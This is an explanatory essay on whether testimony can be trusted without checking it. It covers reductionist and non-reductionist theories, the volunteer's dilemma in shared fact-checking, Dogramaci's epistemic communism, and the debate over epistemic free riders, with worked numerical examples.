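# Free-riding in communities that rely on shared evaluation: can testimony from peers be trusted without verification?

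## Trusting what others say, and leaving the checking to them

An office worker hears from a colleague that expense claims are due on Friday, believes it, and plans the week around it. The worker could check the date on the finance department's web page, but doesn't. People get most of their beliefs this way, including nearly everything they believe about history, medicine and countries they have never visited. Juries, research teams and scientific reviewers also rely on what others tell them, and so do AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks in several steps and often pass results to one another. Trusting colleagues about the date works as long as somebody checks the page now and then, or something else keeps colleagues accurate, but each person who relies on the date has a reason to leave the checking to someone else.

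Philosophers call the colleague's remark *testimony*. The word covers any statement, spoken or written, that is offered as true and that a hearer may believe because someone made it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* notes that it need not be formal testimony in a courtroom. To *verify* or check a statement is to test it by some means other than the word of the person who made it. Opening the finance page counts as a check. Asking a second colleague counts only if that colleague did not get the date from the first. A hearer who skips the check relies on someone else's evidence or reasoning without having it or having examined it. This is called *epistemic dependence*, and the philosopher John Hardwig thought it unavoidable in modern research teams.

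Philosophers disagree about whether a sentence from ChatGPT is testimony. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, some think testimony requires a speaker who bears responsibility for it, and so exclude AI, while others would extend the theory to AI. The broad definition above includes machine statements. A reader who believes a machine's statement without checking it runs the same risk of error whichever side is right.

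### Does a hearer need a reason to believe?

A chemist who personally tested every report would have no time left for new chemistry. So nobody could literally follow the motto that the Royal Society of London, founded in 1660, chose for itself, *nullius in verba* (roughly "take no one's word for it"). Philosophers have therefore argued about what a hearer needs before taking someone's word, and they give two main answers.

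Reductionists hold that the hearer needs positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, which must not themselves rest on more testimony, and must have no unanswered *defeater*, meaning evidence that the statement is false or likely to be. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains, trust in testimony reduces to perception, memory and inference. The worker hears the colleague, remembers that such remarks have usually turned out true, and infers that this one probably is too. David Hume gave the classic version in *Of Miracles* (1748), writing that our confidence in witnesses comes from "no other principle than our observation of the veracity of human testimony". In his view, experience has taught us that people have decent memories, lean towards the truth, and feel shame when caught in a falsehood. But shame is a safeguard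 only if someone checks what people say and catches the falsehoods.

Global reductionists hold that hearers need reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody could collect such reasons. A hearer would have to confirm a great many reports about history, biology and so on at first hand, which nobody has time to do, and asking other people to confirm them only adds more testimony. If the requirement stands, hardly anyone is justified in believing what they hear. Local reductionists require only reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. The worker may have such reasons, knowing that the colleague has been right about deadlines for years. But a traveller in a new country who asks a stranger for directions to the hotel seems justified in believing the answer while knowing next to nothing about the stranger. Tim Kenyon has replied that the situation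 itself gives the traveller information that supports the inference. This reply has some merit, since few people gain anything by misdirecting tourists. Still, reductionism differs less from non-reductionism as the reasons it accepts become weaker.

Non-reductionists think a hearer is entitled by default to believe what people say, unless there is a reason not to. In 1764, Thomas Reid argued that if trust came from reasoning and experience, it would grow along with them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his observation that trust is instead strongest in childhood and is later limited by experience. Small children are a difficult case for any reductionist because they have not had time to gather evidence of their parents' reliability.

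The usual objection to non-reductionism is that it licenses gullibility. A reader who comes across an anonymous blog may have no evidence for or against what it says, and believing it anyway looks careless. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson answer that a non-reductionist can also require hearers to stay alert for signs of unreliability. That brings non-reductionism close to reductionism. It also relies heavily on alertness, and some research in social psychology suggests that people are bad at telling when a particular statement is false, although other researchers read the evidence differently. Jennifer Lackey's compromise requires the hearer to have some modest reasons and the speaker to actually be reliable, though the hearer has little control over the speaker's reliability.

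### What one hearer should pay for a check

None of these philosophers would have the worker open the finance page after every remark about deadlines. For a hearer acting alone, there is a simple rule for when to bother. Let c be the cost of checking, p the chance that the statement is wrong, and L the loss from acting on it if it is wrong. Believing without a check costs p × L on average. Checking costs c for certain and, if the check is conclusive and comes in time, removes the risk. So it pays to check when

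c < p × L.

Suppose the colleague is wrong about such dates one time in twenty, and a late claim costs the worker 60 dollars. The expected loss is 5% of 60, or 3 dollars. Opening the page takes a minute, worth perhaps 30 cents, so the worker should open it. If the only way to check were half an hour of phone calls, worth 9 dollars, it would make more sense to take the colleague's word. The same is true of the one-minute check if the colleague errs only once in 500 times, because the expected loss is then 12 cents. Trusting without checking is therefore often sensible, but it depends on the colleague's error rate, which a hearer can estimate only from past checks, their own or other people's. Someone who never checks has no way to notice that a good source has become unreliable.

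People do not seem to follow the rule very closely. Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang (2025), in *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior*, had 662 people in the United States judge whether 18 news items were true. Some participants could press a button, up to nine times, to reveal the answer, and some earned 20 cents for each correct judgement. By the rule, the bonus should increase checking, because it makes errors more expensive. But participants checked about 40% of the items without the bonus and 39% with it, and a one-dollar bonus in a follow-up made no significant difference. The cap weakens this result a little, as people were already using about seven of their nine checks. Participants checked less when they had heard the news before or found it easy to judge. Neither feeling was a very reliable guide, given that participants without the button got only 54% of the items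 right, compared with 72% for those who had it.

### When one check serves everyone

Suppose that ten people in the office heard the colleague. If one of them opens the page and writes to the rest, all ten are safe. The confirmed date is then a *public good*, a benefit, like street lighting, that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that one person's use does not reduce. If the checker could withhold it from anyone who did not pay, it would be an *excludable good*, like a seat at the theatre. A *free rider* is someone who benefits from a shared effort without contributing to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, people are tempted to free ride when a member's benefit depends mainly on what the others do, when contributing burdens a member more than it benefits them, and when one member's choice hardly affects anyone else's.

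Hume saw this problem too. He wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows that the project will fail without him, but a thousand neighbours cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest. He also described something very similar with testimony. An ancient impostor named Alexander passed himself off as a prophet in Paphlagonia, in what is now northern Turkey. Learned men elsewhere were content to mock the stories and did not look for the facts that would have refuted them. Alexander's following spread until the emperor Marcus Aurelius staked a military expedition on his prophecies. A refutation would have helped the whole empire, but whoever wrote it would have had to do the work, and the learned men, who already disbelieved the stories, did not need one.

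The meadow needs many people's work, but one person can look up a date for everyone. The sociologist Diekmann (1985) analysed this second kind of situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each of n members decides whether to check, at a cost c. If at least one member checks, everyone gains b, including those who did nothing; otherwise nobody gains. Checking is worthwhile even for a member acting alone, because c is smaller than b. In the office, c is 30 cents and b is 3 dollars, the expected loss that a check removes. A member's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. They should skip the check if they expect someone else to do it, and check if they expect that nobody else will.

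Suppose the members are all alike and each skips with the same probability q. A member who checks ends up with b − c for certain. A member who skips gets b unless the other n − 1 all skip too, which happens with probability q^(n−1), so skipping is worth b × (1 − q^(n−1)) on average. In equilibrium the two must be equal, because otherwise every member would switch to whichever paid more. Setting them equal gives c = b × q^(n−1), and therefore

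q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

The chance that nobody checks is q multiplied by itself n times, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). With c/b = 0.1, as in the office, the numbers come out like this:

| Members | Chance that a given member checks | Average number of checkers | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 68% | 2.1 | 3.2% |
| 5 | 44% | 2.2 | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 2.3 | 9.8% |

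Although the larger group has more people who could check, it is more likely that nobody will. It also wastes effort, because on average more than two of the ten members check when one would be enough. Each member's expected gain is b − c, or 2.70 dollars, at every group size, the same as a member would get by checking alone. The danger is modest in this example. Nobody checks 7.7% of the time and the date is wrong in one case out of twenty, so an unchecked error gets through about once in 260 cases. But when one does, it affects all ten people.

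Economists usually count leaving the checking to others as free riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term more strictly and excludes the game of chicken, which is the two-player volunteer's dilemma. The difference matters for remedies, because each member of Diekmann's group would rather check than have no one check. If a check cost 5 dollars instead of 30 cents, no member would check for their own sake, even though a single check would save the ten of them 30 dollars in total.

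The result also assumes that members choose at the same moment, are all alike, and cannot talk to each other. Weesie (1994) pointed out in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* that if members can watch one another, they must decide how long to wait in the hope that someone else will go first. If they differ, the person who already has the finance page open is the obvious one to check. If they can talk, they can appoint a checker, and one check at 30 cents is enough, but the other nine then have to take the checker's word that the check took place. Bergstrom (2012) showed in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* that a larger group is still more likely to have no volunteer when only one of those who come forward has to act, so simply preventing duplicate work does not help.

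*An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the formula implies. This alone doesn't show that larger groups fail more often. If each of ten members still checked 40% of the time, independently of the others, all ten would skip checking in only 0.6% of cases.

There is also reason to expect large groups to do better than the formula predicts. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave 10 dollars to all but one member of each group and let any of the others give up 1 or 4 dollars to help the one who got nothing. Depending on the cost and on whether the room would learn who had paid, between 15% and 36% of subjects acted as if they wanted to do the good deed themselves, volunteering at the first possible moment. Such people make larger groups more likely to produce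 a volunteer. If they make up 22% of the population, the estimate for the anonymous 1-dollar version, a random group of ten has about an 8% chance of containing none of them, while a group of thirty almost always contains at least one. It is less clear that anyone gets the same satisfaction from looking up a deadline, particularly when the date they were given turns out to be right.

People may sometimes fail to check claims without deliberately leaving the work to others. Columbia Business School reported eight experiments by Gita Johar, Rachel Meng and Youjung Jun in which participants flagged 35% fewer statements for later checking when they believed that others were present. The researchers considered free riding, but their evidence mostly favoured the explanation that people feel safe in a crowd and lower their guard. Participants in the group setting who first did an exercise to make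 them vigilant checked nearly twice as many statements as those who did not. Warning such a group might therefore increase checking more than paying its members would.

### Justified hearers and reliable communities

A hearer can be justified in believing the date without knowing any of this. The worker's colleague has been right for years and nothing seems wrong, so a local reductionist and a non-reductionist would both allow the belief. But the finance department may have moved the deadline, and perhaps nobody has opened the page since. In that case, the worker and everyone else who believed the colleague are justified but wrong. Whether a hearer is justified is a separate question from whether the community keeps its testimony reliable. Some philosophers connect the two by arguing that justification depends partly on how reliable testimony is in the hearer's surroundings, a view that the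 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as controversial. Even if they are right, a hearer who justifiably trusts testimony does not help keep it reliable by doing so.

Someone has to do the checking, or something has to take its place. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the Islamic tradition accepted a report of the Prophet's words or deeds as authentic only after scholars had verified that every person in the chain of transmission was an honest and reliable memorizer. A believer who later trusted the report relied on the scholars' work. If the scholars had stopped checking, the believer's own reasons for trust would have seemed the same for a long time. Few communities check testimony this thoroughly, and the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci has proposed that shared standards of reasoning can make it trustworthy without such checks.

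## Dogramaci's proposal that shared standards make testimony trustworthy

People often call each other's beliefs irrational, such as a gambler's belief that a losing streak must end soon or a neighbour's belief that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job. In *Reverse Engineering Epistemic Evaluations*, Dogramaci (2012) argues that the purpose of these remarks is to push everyone towards the same ways of forming beliefs, and that people who form beliefs in the same way can trust each other's testimony without checking it.

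### Norman and Dupe

Dogramaci assumes that calling beliefs rational or irrational is useful because it helps people reach the truth about things that interest them. This fits most everyday cases, in which people say "irrational" when someone is drifting away from the truth. But two characters from earlier philosophy do not fit. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a clairvoyant who has no idea that his visions are very reliable. Stewart Cohen discussed Dupe, whose experiences all come from an evil demon, so that nearly everything Dupe seems to see is an illusion. Many people call Norman's beliefs irrational and Dupe's rational, which looks backwards if the words are meant to steer people towards the truth.

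Not everyone wants to criticise Norman. Dogramaci replies that even a temptation to criticise someone we know is reliable needs explaining. He also gives less exotic cases. In the film *A Beautiful Mind*, the mathematician John Nash does not know that he has schizophrenia and reasons brilliantly about spy codes that do not exist. Dogramaci thinks viewers feel no urge to call him irrational. The logician Gottlob Frege relied on a principle about sets that Bertrand Russell later showed to be contradictory. Many would still say that Frege's conclusions were rational at the time.

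### How criticism spreads a rule

Suppose a roulette player believes that red is due after a run of black. A friend calls this irrational, and the player gives up the belief. The next evening, after a run of red, the player believes that black is due. The friend will make the same complaint, so the first complaint cannot have been only about the belief that red was due. Dogramaci concludes that such complaints are about *belief-forming rules*, which are general ways of moving from evidence to belief. People can follow these rules without being able to state them, just as they can speak grammatically without being able to state the grammar.

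He adds that people tend to use the words to praise the rules they follow themselves, and that praise and blame tend to make others follow those rules too. Calling an absent third person silly may influence a listener more than criticising the listener directly, because it gives less offence. If everybody influences everybody else in this way, the community moves towards a shared set of rules. Dogramaci allows that people may be born with much of this agreement, in which case criticism helps to correct lapses. This is useful because people notice other people's biases more readily than their own.

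Dogramaci thinks that evidence and argument cannot change the most basic rules of reasoning, which people follow without relying on any other rule. If someone believes whatever the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, prints, a friend can change their mind by pointing to its past mistakes, because the reader already has a way of learning from past mistakes. But generalising from a sample is a basic rule, so someone who jumps to conclusions from three odd facts will weigh any new evidence just as hastily. Dogramaci thinks that changing such a rule takes "a more brutish kind of force", the sting of disapproval. That would explain why people need the word "irrational" when they already have "unreliable".

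This may be too strong. A hasty person could hear of three occasions when haste led to mistakes and decide from those three cases alone to be more careful. Dogramaci could answer that this person has only added a new rule on top of the old basic one. But if the new rule makes them as careful as everyone else, their testimony is just as good. The claim that disapproval changes how people reason also needs more support than he gives it, since some people who are told they are irrational surely just stop talking to the critic. He relies on common experience and on Adam Smith's remark that nature gave people a desire to please and a dislike of offending.

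Nicholas Tebben and John Waterman objected that a person who changes rules under pressure had no reason to change and is therefore alienated from the new rules, which then give no reasons for belief. Graham, Bachman and colleagues (2015), in *Epistemic Evaluations*, reply that if Barney adopts Abigail's rules only because she disapproved of his old ones, he may have had no reason to switch, but the rules can still give him reasons once he has them. This seems right, since a child who learns arithmetic to please a teacher has good reason to believe the sums. But the reply would apply equally well if Abigail's rules were worse than Barney's old ones.

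### What shared rules save

Dogramaci calls his view *epistemic communism*. When people share rules, each can serve as an *epistemic surrogate* for the others, a stand-in who draws the conclusion they would have drawn from the same evidence. If a colleague reads on the finance department's page that expense claims are due on Friday and tells a worker, the worker would have concluded the same from the page. The worker therefore doesn't need to see the page, nor does the colleague need to keep a copy. Surrogates can also divide the reasoning among themselves. One may be quick at long deductions and another good at inventing explanations, and the rest can use the results without repeating the work.

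The alternative is to vet each speaker. To find out whether Norman is reliable, someone has to learn a good deal about the subject of his visions by other means and compare the two. Dogramaci (2013), in *Communist Conventions for Deductive Reasoning*, gives a mathematical version. A team of mathematicians is trying to prove as many interesting results as it can with as little effort as possible. One member, called Peirce, announces without any intermediate steps that

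((p → q) → p) → p,

where the arrow means "if … then". This formula, Peirce's Law, is true in standard logic whatever p and q stand for, but it is far from obvious. The others cannot tell Peirce's leap from a crank's. They have to derive the formula by steps that they accept, such as *modus ponens*, which takes them from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". By the time they have done so, his announcement has saved them nothing. So it makes sense for them to call his leap irrational even though it never leads to a false conclusion.

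The same reasoning explains the verdict on Norman. His neighbours criticise how he forms beliefs, but his visions can still be useful. They can tell him that the visions have a good record, and he can then reason from that record as anyone else would. Dupe already follows the shared rules, and his only problem is bad evidence. Telling him about the demon would help, but calling him irrational would push him away from good rules.

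This is a neat solution, but the philosophers who discuss Norman know from the start that he is reliable, so they would not have needed to vet him anyway. Dogramaci has to say that they are applying a general habit. He argues in the sequel that a standard with exceptions would be more complicated without being more useful, and this makes such a habit fairly plausible.

Dogramaci's claims are more modest than the name "communism" might suggest. He assumes that each person can rationally believe their own basic rules to be reliable, because otherwise nobody could rationally believe much. He also allows a hearer to believe a speaker who follows different rules, as long as the hearer rationally takes the speaker to be likely to report the truth. A long record of success could establish that for Norman, but relying on shared rules takes less effort than checking a record.

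If Dogramaci is right about the effort required, he has an answer to Coady's objection that nobody could collect enough first-hand evidence that testimony is reliable. Hearers could monitor how other people reason and trust them as they trust themselves, without confirming each report.

But hearers would have to know who shares their rules. Dogramaci thinks this is easy to recognise, because people are constantly criticising each other. Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016), in *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support*, concede that hearers may have to investigate who conforms, but reply that this need shrinks as more people conform. However, a bare conclusion does not reveal the rule behind it. The colleague who says "Friday" may have read the page or may have guessed. The worker has to ask for the evidence to find out, and surrogates were supposed to make that unnecessary. Asking now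 and then might be enough and would take much less effort than asking every time, but somebody would still have to do it.

### When good reasoners mislead a hearer

Dogramaci uses the 2008 contest between Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama for the US Democratic presidential nomination to show how accepting conclusions without their evidence can go wrong. In the example, early polls favour Clinton, and a speaker who has seen only these concludes that the party will nominate a woman. Later polls favour Obama, and a second speaker who has seen only those concludes that the party will nominate a black candidate. Both speakers reason well, but a hearer who believes them both can deduce that the party will nominate a black woman, which nobody has any evidence for.

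Suppose, for illustration, that each speaker is 80% confident. A hearer who treats the two reports as independent will put the chance of a black woman at 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The real chance is close to zero, because neither of the leading candidates is a black woman. The early polls supported "a woman" only by supporting Clinton, and the later polls supported "a black candidate" only by supporting Obama, which counts against Clinton. In general, two bodies of evidence can each support a different belief but together count against both beliefs being true.

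Dogramaci advises remembering a little more than the conclusion. A hearer who knew that the early polls favoured Clinton and the later ones Obama would see that the reports conflict. Without the names, nothing looks wrong, because "a woman" and "a black candidate" could describe the same person. It is easier to be careful when the conflict is visible, as in Dogramaci and Horowitz's example of someone who has just found Bob's office empty and should not believe even an excellent surrogate who says that Bob is in it. Cases like the polling one are probably rarer, but they should become more common as people divide up the work of collecting evidence, since hearers then combine more conclusions from people who have seen different things.

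### Shared mistakes, old evidence and lies

People who share rules can trust each other's reasoning as much as their own, which is too much if the rules are bad. Dogramaci accepts in the sequel that a team coordinated on an invalid rule will do poorly. In a betting club whose members all believe that numbers which have not come up for a while are due, members would call each other's bets rational, and each would be a perfect surrogate for the rest. Asking ten of them for a number would be no better than asking one, because they would all make the same mistake, as similar AI models sometimes do.

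Some shared mistakes come to light anyway. Russell found the contradiction in Frege's principle, and the gamblers can count their losses. But the pressure that makes a community's rules uniform also makes it less likely that someone with a different rule will be there to question them. Dogramaci's treatment of Norman helps a little, since an outsider with a good record can still contribute evidence. However, the community has to be willing to check that record, and it has little reason to do so if it is confident in its own rules.

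Good rules also don't protect against bad evidence. A colleague who reasons faultlessly from a printout of last year's deadline is in much the same position as Dupe. By Dogramaci's account, the others in the office should call the colleague's belief rational even though it is out of date.

Shared rules also do not make people honest. A colleague who wants the others to miss a deadline can reason exactly as they do and still tell them the wrong date. Dogramaci acknowledges this too. His proposal concerns reliable belief, but reliable testimony also requires honest reporting, and for that he points to separate research on how people guard against deception. He admits that detecting liars slows the system down, but thinks that people mostly trust each other without making that effort. That may well be true, but it does not show how often their trust is justified.

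### How closely the rules must match

Dogramaci and Horowitz use the proposal to argue for *uniqueness*, the thesis that a given body of evidence permits only one rational view. If two rational people could draw different conclusions from the same evidence, learning that a speaker is rational would not tell a hearer that the speaker believes what the hearer would have believed on that evidence. Encouraging people to be rational would then do less to make testimony safe. Dogramaci and Horowitz infer that uniqueness is true because it best explains why this encouragement is so valuable. Greco and Hedden (2016), in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology*, also defend uniqueness, partly on the grounds that calling people rational helps others decide whose opinions to defer to.

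One objection is that approximate surrogates would be good enough and easier to produce. Dogramaci and Horowitz doubt that they would be easier, because people can work out what the evidence supports by asking what they themselves would believe if they had it, which is no harder than working out a permitted range. They add that a high standard can be worth having even if hardly anyone meets it, as when a teacher marks strictly to get better papers.

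But a hearer rarely needs the speaker's view to be exactly what the hearer would have concluded from the same evidence. Someone who is told there is a 70% chance of rain, and who would have said 75%, takes an umbrella either way. If near agreement makes testimony almost as useful as exact agreement, the value of praising rational belief is only weak evidence that exactly one view is rational.

### Is rationality a convention?

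Communism may explain why people call modus ponens rational and Peirce's leap irrational, but not what makes modus ponens rational. Dogramaci thinks probably nothing does. Some complete systems of logic take Peirce's Law as a starting point, so a community of aliens could coordinate on rules that included Peirce's leap and left out modus ponens, and could trust each other's deductions just as safely. He compares our rules to the waggle dance honeybees use to signal to each other. The bees did not choose it, but another signalling system would have worked equally well, so it is a kind of convention fixed by nature.

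Many philosophers have looked for a deep property that all rational rules share and that explains why they are rational. Dogramaci argues that if nature gave us an arbitrary set of rules out of many equally good ones, it would be a fluke for our set to have such a property. He says this makes a successful theory of rationality improbable but not impossible. He offers no argument for his premise that most of the alternative sets lack a deep property of their own.

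Dogramaci requires the shared rules to be reliable, and powerful enough to reach plenty of interesting conclusions. A community that agreed to believe whatever it wished were true would get nothing from the agreement. Only the choice among sets of rules that meet these conditions is an arbitrary convention, like the choice between driving on the left and driving on the right, which work equally well provided that everyone does the same.

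In *Dogramaci's Deflationism About Rationality*, DeWitt replies that even this choice is not arbitrary for human beings. People find modus ponens far easier to use than Peirce's leap because of how human minds work, so some sets of rules serve coordination much better than others. Dogramaci had anticipated this reply and asked readers to leave psychology aside and compare only the intrinsic features of the rules, but DeWitt sees no good reason to do so. He borrows an idea from David Enoch and Joshua Schechter, who think that basic rules are justified if people cannot do without them in projects that rationality requires, such as planning for different contingencies. Being the set of rules that actual humans need for all such projects could then be the sort of deep property that Dogramaci thinks is missing.

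DeWitt seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange. Dogramaci argues that sharing rules reduces effort, but the effort a rule takes to use depends on the minds that use it. It is odd to count the effort of vetting Peirce but ignore the effort of thinking like him. It is less clear whether DeWitt's property explains anything, because it relies on the idea that some projects are rationally required, which he adopts only as a working assumption. Either way, his objection does not undermine epistemic communism. He is quite sympathetic to it and objects only to the step from there to conventionalism.

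### Standards that serve the community

Hannon and Woodard, in *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*, use Dogramaci's idea to explain why standards of belief apply even to people who would be better off ignoring them. In their example, Alexei comes across strong evidence that his wife, Anna, is having an affair. If he believed it, he would turn cold towards her and the marriage would end, which would destroy him. So he convinces himself that she is faithful. Most people would say that he is not believing as he should, even if the belief is good for him. This is awkward for the view that standards of belief get their authority from being useful to the believer.

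Hannon and Woodard answer that the standards are useful to the community. People depend on each other for information, and everyone is sometimes tempted to believe what is pleasant or to settle for too little evidence. If members gave in to these temptations, the community could not rely on their testimony. It therefore holds all of them to the same standards, whatever each of them wants. The standards are "in force because they are enforced". People criticise careless believers and trust them less afterwards, which is a real penalty for anyone who wants others to listen.

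Hannon and Woodard claim that others can fairly criticise Alexei whether or not he has a reason to face the evidence, much as a club can hold a member to a rule he would rather ignore. The community's goals may not give him such a reason, since he need not share them. Some philosophers will find this unsatisfying, because it seems odd to say that someone ought to do what they have no reason to do. Hannon and Woodard accept the oddity and think that people with no reason at all to believe responsibly are very rare.

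The account also improves on Dogramaci's by explaining why people might reason carefully when nobody is watching. Hannon and Woodard think that most members come to care about the standards for their own sake, and they borrow Bernard Williams's idea that a practice of sharing information works better when people value truth for more than its usefulness. A colleague who would be ashamed to pass on a guess is likely to check the finance page before mentioning Friday. But parents, teachers and peers have to instil that shame, and other people have to keep criticising those who lack it. This takes time and can end friendships, and Tebben and Waterman objected that each member has a reason to leave it to others.

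## The free-rider objection to shared standards, and the replies

On Dogramaci's epistemic communism, people make testimony trustworthy by pressing each other to reason alike, which requires many people to apply the pressure. Tebben and Waterman (2014), in *Epistemic Free Riders and Reasons to Trust Testimony*, argue that this system is vulnerable to people who benefit from the pressure without applying any themselves. For example, when a friend talks a roulette player out of believing that red is due, everyone who later relies on the player's word benefits a little, but the friend has spent part of the evening on it and may have started a quarrel. Tebben and Waterman think the system can work if people also trade testimony in something like a market.

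### Why each member would rather leave it to others

Tebben and Waterman argue that critics mainly lose opportunities, because finding and correcting other people's errors takes "time that one does not spend pursuing one's own ends". In return, critics live among people whose word is safe to take, but people who never criticise anybody get the same benefit. Graham and colleagues compare this to a train that is funded by ticket sales but has no conductor. Passengers reach their destination whether or not they have paid, as long as enough other people buy tickets to keep the train running.

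An invented example makes the conflict clearer. Suppose a community has 20 members. Evaluating someone's reasoning costs the evaluator 2 units of time and effort, and the resulting improvement in reliability is worth 0.5 units to each member, the evaluator included. One evaluation is then worth 20 × 0.5 = 10 to the group, five times what it costs. But the evaluator gets only 0.5 of this and pays 2, a net loss of 1.5. If k of the other members evaluate, a member who also evaluates ends up with

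0.5 × (k + 1) − 2,

while a member who does not ends up with 0.5 × k. Not evaluating is better by 1.5 whatever k is:

| Other members who evaluate | Result for a member who evaluates | Result for a member who does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 19 | 8 | 9.5 |

If all 20 members reason this way, each gets 0 when each could have had 8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the non-production form of the free-rider problem. In the milder form, some members contribute anyway, so the group gets the good but produces it inefficiently.

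Unlike in the volunteer's dilemma, nobody here would evaluate out of self-interest. A larger community would not change this. With 200 members, one evaluation would be worth 100 to the group, but the evaluator would still lose 1.5.

The example assumes that every evaluation adds the same amount. In practice, the first person to criticise the roulette player probably does more good than the tenth, so a community might manage quite well with a few critics who enjoy correcting others. Such people are common, but they may not be the best reasoners, and a community that relies on them will tend to adopt their rules.

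### A market for testimony

Tebben and Waterman's remedy starts from the claim that testimony is an excludable good. Someone who knows something can withhold it until they get something in return, such as money, a favour or other information. They think evaluators do better in such exchanges for two reasons. By criticising others, evaluators signal that they follow the right rules themselves, so people will give more for their testimony. People also bring their ideas to good evaluators for feedback, so these evaluators hear things that others do not.

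These advantages must be worth more than 1.5 per evaluation to reverse the result in the example. Suppose that the other 19 members each give the evaluator slightly better terms, worth 0.1. The evaluator receives 1.9 in total and gains 0.5 + 1.9 − 2 = 0.4. The others also gain 0.4 each, because they give up 0.1 for an evaluation worth 0.5 to them, so they could offer much better terms and still benefit.

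Normally a bargain of this kind would fail for the same reason as before. If the 20 members took up a collection for their critic, each would hope that the others paid. It therefore matters a great deal to the remedy that testimony is excludable, meaning that a hearer who offers nothing in return does not get it. The evaluator still cannot demand a return for the improvement in the roulette player's reasoning, which benefits anyone who talks to the player. But the criticism lets the evaluator get more in return for testimony on other subjects, much as a brewery might pay for a public fountain because its name on the stone sells beer.

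The arrangement depends on criticism being a good signal of how well the critic reasons, and often it is a poor one. Anyone can call astrology silly, including people who reason badly about everything else. Finding the flaw in a colleague's calculation is much harder to fake, but the audience has to follow the calculation to be impressed, which takes some of the time that trusting each other was meant to save. Buyers also judge critics by the standards the buyers already hold. In the betting club whose members all think that overdue numbers come up, a member who scolds a sceptic will raise the value of their own tips, so members would be rewarded for spreading a bad rule.

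A market may produce too little evaluation even when the signal is good. In *The Market for Evaluations*, Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser (1999) studied evaluations shared over the internet and concluded that barter and free provision often lead to "woefully inefficient outcomes". They expected payments in money to become much more common. Ordinary conversation is mostly barter at best, so a market for testimony might reward some evaluation and still leave a community with much less than it needs. But millions of people write product reviews for free, which suggests that people also have reasons other than payment to share evaluations.

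### Cheap evaluations and expensive ones

Graham and colleagues doubt that there is much of a problem, because evaluating someone may take almost no effort. Their example is a person who says that Zargon created the universe out of a pizza in less than a day, which a hearer would reject at once. If the speaker knows that, the hearer does not have to say anything. The argument draws on Philip Pettit's point that people form opinions of each other automatically and often know what others think of them, so disapproval can influence behaviour without anyone having to express it. At the other extreme, judging how someone came to believe something about the chemical structure of the carbohydrates in pizza might require going back to college. Graham and colleagues say that how much evaluation a community needs is an empirical question that is hard to answer.

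The point about effort is right as far as it goes. In the example, a member gains by evaluating whenever the effort is below 0.5, even without a market. But the errors that are easiest to reject, such as those about Zargon, are also the least likely to mislead anyone. A colleague who has misread a table or generalised from six customers to all of them is more dangerous because the conclusion sounds reasonable, and someone has to look at the table or ask about the six customers to find the mistake. Evaluation is therefore likely to be too rare mainly where it would be most useful.

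A footnote in Graham and colleagues' paper supports Tebben and Waterman more than the rest of the paper does. In it, they remark that free riding is not very pressing when a community already agrees on its rules, because there is little left to correct. The problem arises when someone introduces a new rule. Others then have to evaluate it to restore agreement, and if each does better by leaving this to someone else, the community may never agree again.

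New rules are also the least likely to be easy to evaluate. People can reject Zargon in a second because they have met similar claims before and know what everyone else thinks of them. But suppose a new employee estimates how long projects will take by asking staff to bet on the finishing date. Nobody in the office has a ready opinion of this method. Someone would have to compare a year of its forecasts with the actual dates, and the automatic disapproval that Pettit describes is no substitute for that comparison. The method may also be better than the old one, in which case the office would be worse off if people criticised it out of habit. So the free-rider objection seems right about unfamiliar ways of forming beliefs, even if it exaggerates the difficulty of keeping familiar ones in use. Communities cannot avoid unfamiliar ones for long, since children and newcomers keep arriving.

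### Selling what one cannot take back

Graham and colleagues have stronger objections to the remedy. They question whether people really pay for testimony. Courts pay expert witnesses a great deal, but these cases are rare, and the court is paying for the use of methods that most people do not share. Epistemic communism is about the rules that everybody shares, so we can infer little about the value of following them from the high price of expertise.

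They also deny that testimony is clearly an excludable good. Once a speaker has told someone a fact, the speaker cannot control what happens to it, and the hearer can post it online for everyone to read. In the example, suppose five members deal with the evaluator and pass everything on to the other fourteen. The evaluator now collects 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 per evaluation, for a net loss of 1. The five would have to give more than 0.3 each to make evaluating worthwhile, and each would rather be one of the fourteen.

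This objection does not apply to the first telling. Graham and colleagues accept that people often need to ask one particular person, because only that person knows what they had for lunch or can see into the next room. That person can withhold the answer until they have told someone, so testimony is excludable for a while. The market should therefore work best for information that loses its value before it spreads, such as which of two queues is moving faster, and worst for general facts that stay useful for years. Unfortunately, these are the facts people most often take on trust about history and medicine.

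It is also not obvious that evaluators benefit from being sought out. Someone who needs to get from Los Angeles to Phoenix quickly gains nothing from a visitor who wants to discuss French culture. Even relevant testimony may be useless if the visitor reached it by a bad rule, and the evaluator loses time finding that out. Graham and colleagues, who are university teachers, compare this to grading student papers, which they do because it is their job and from which they rarely learn anything new. The comparison seems right for evaluators who attract confused people, but a good evaluator whose visitors are mostly competent might learn a lot, as journal editors presumably do. Because the effect could go either way, being sought out is an unreliable incentive.

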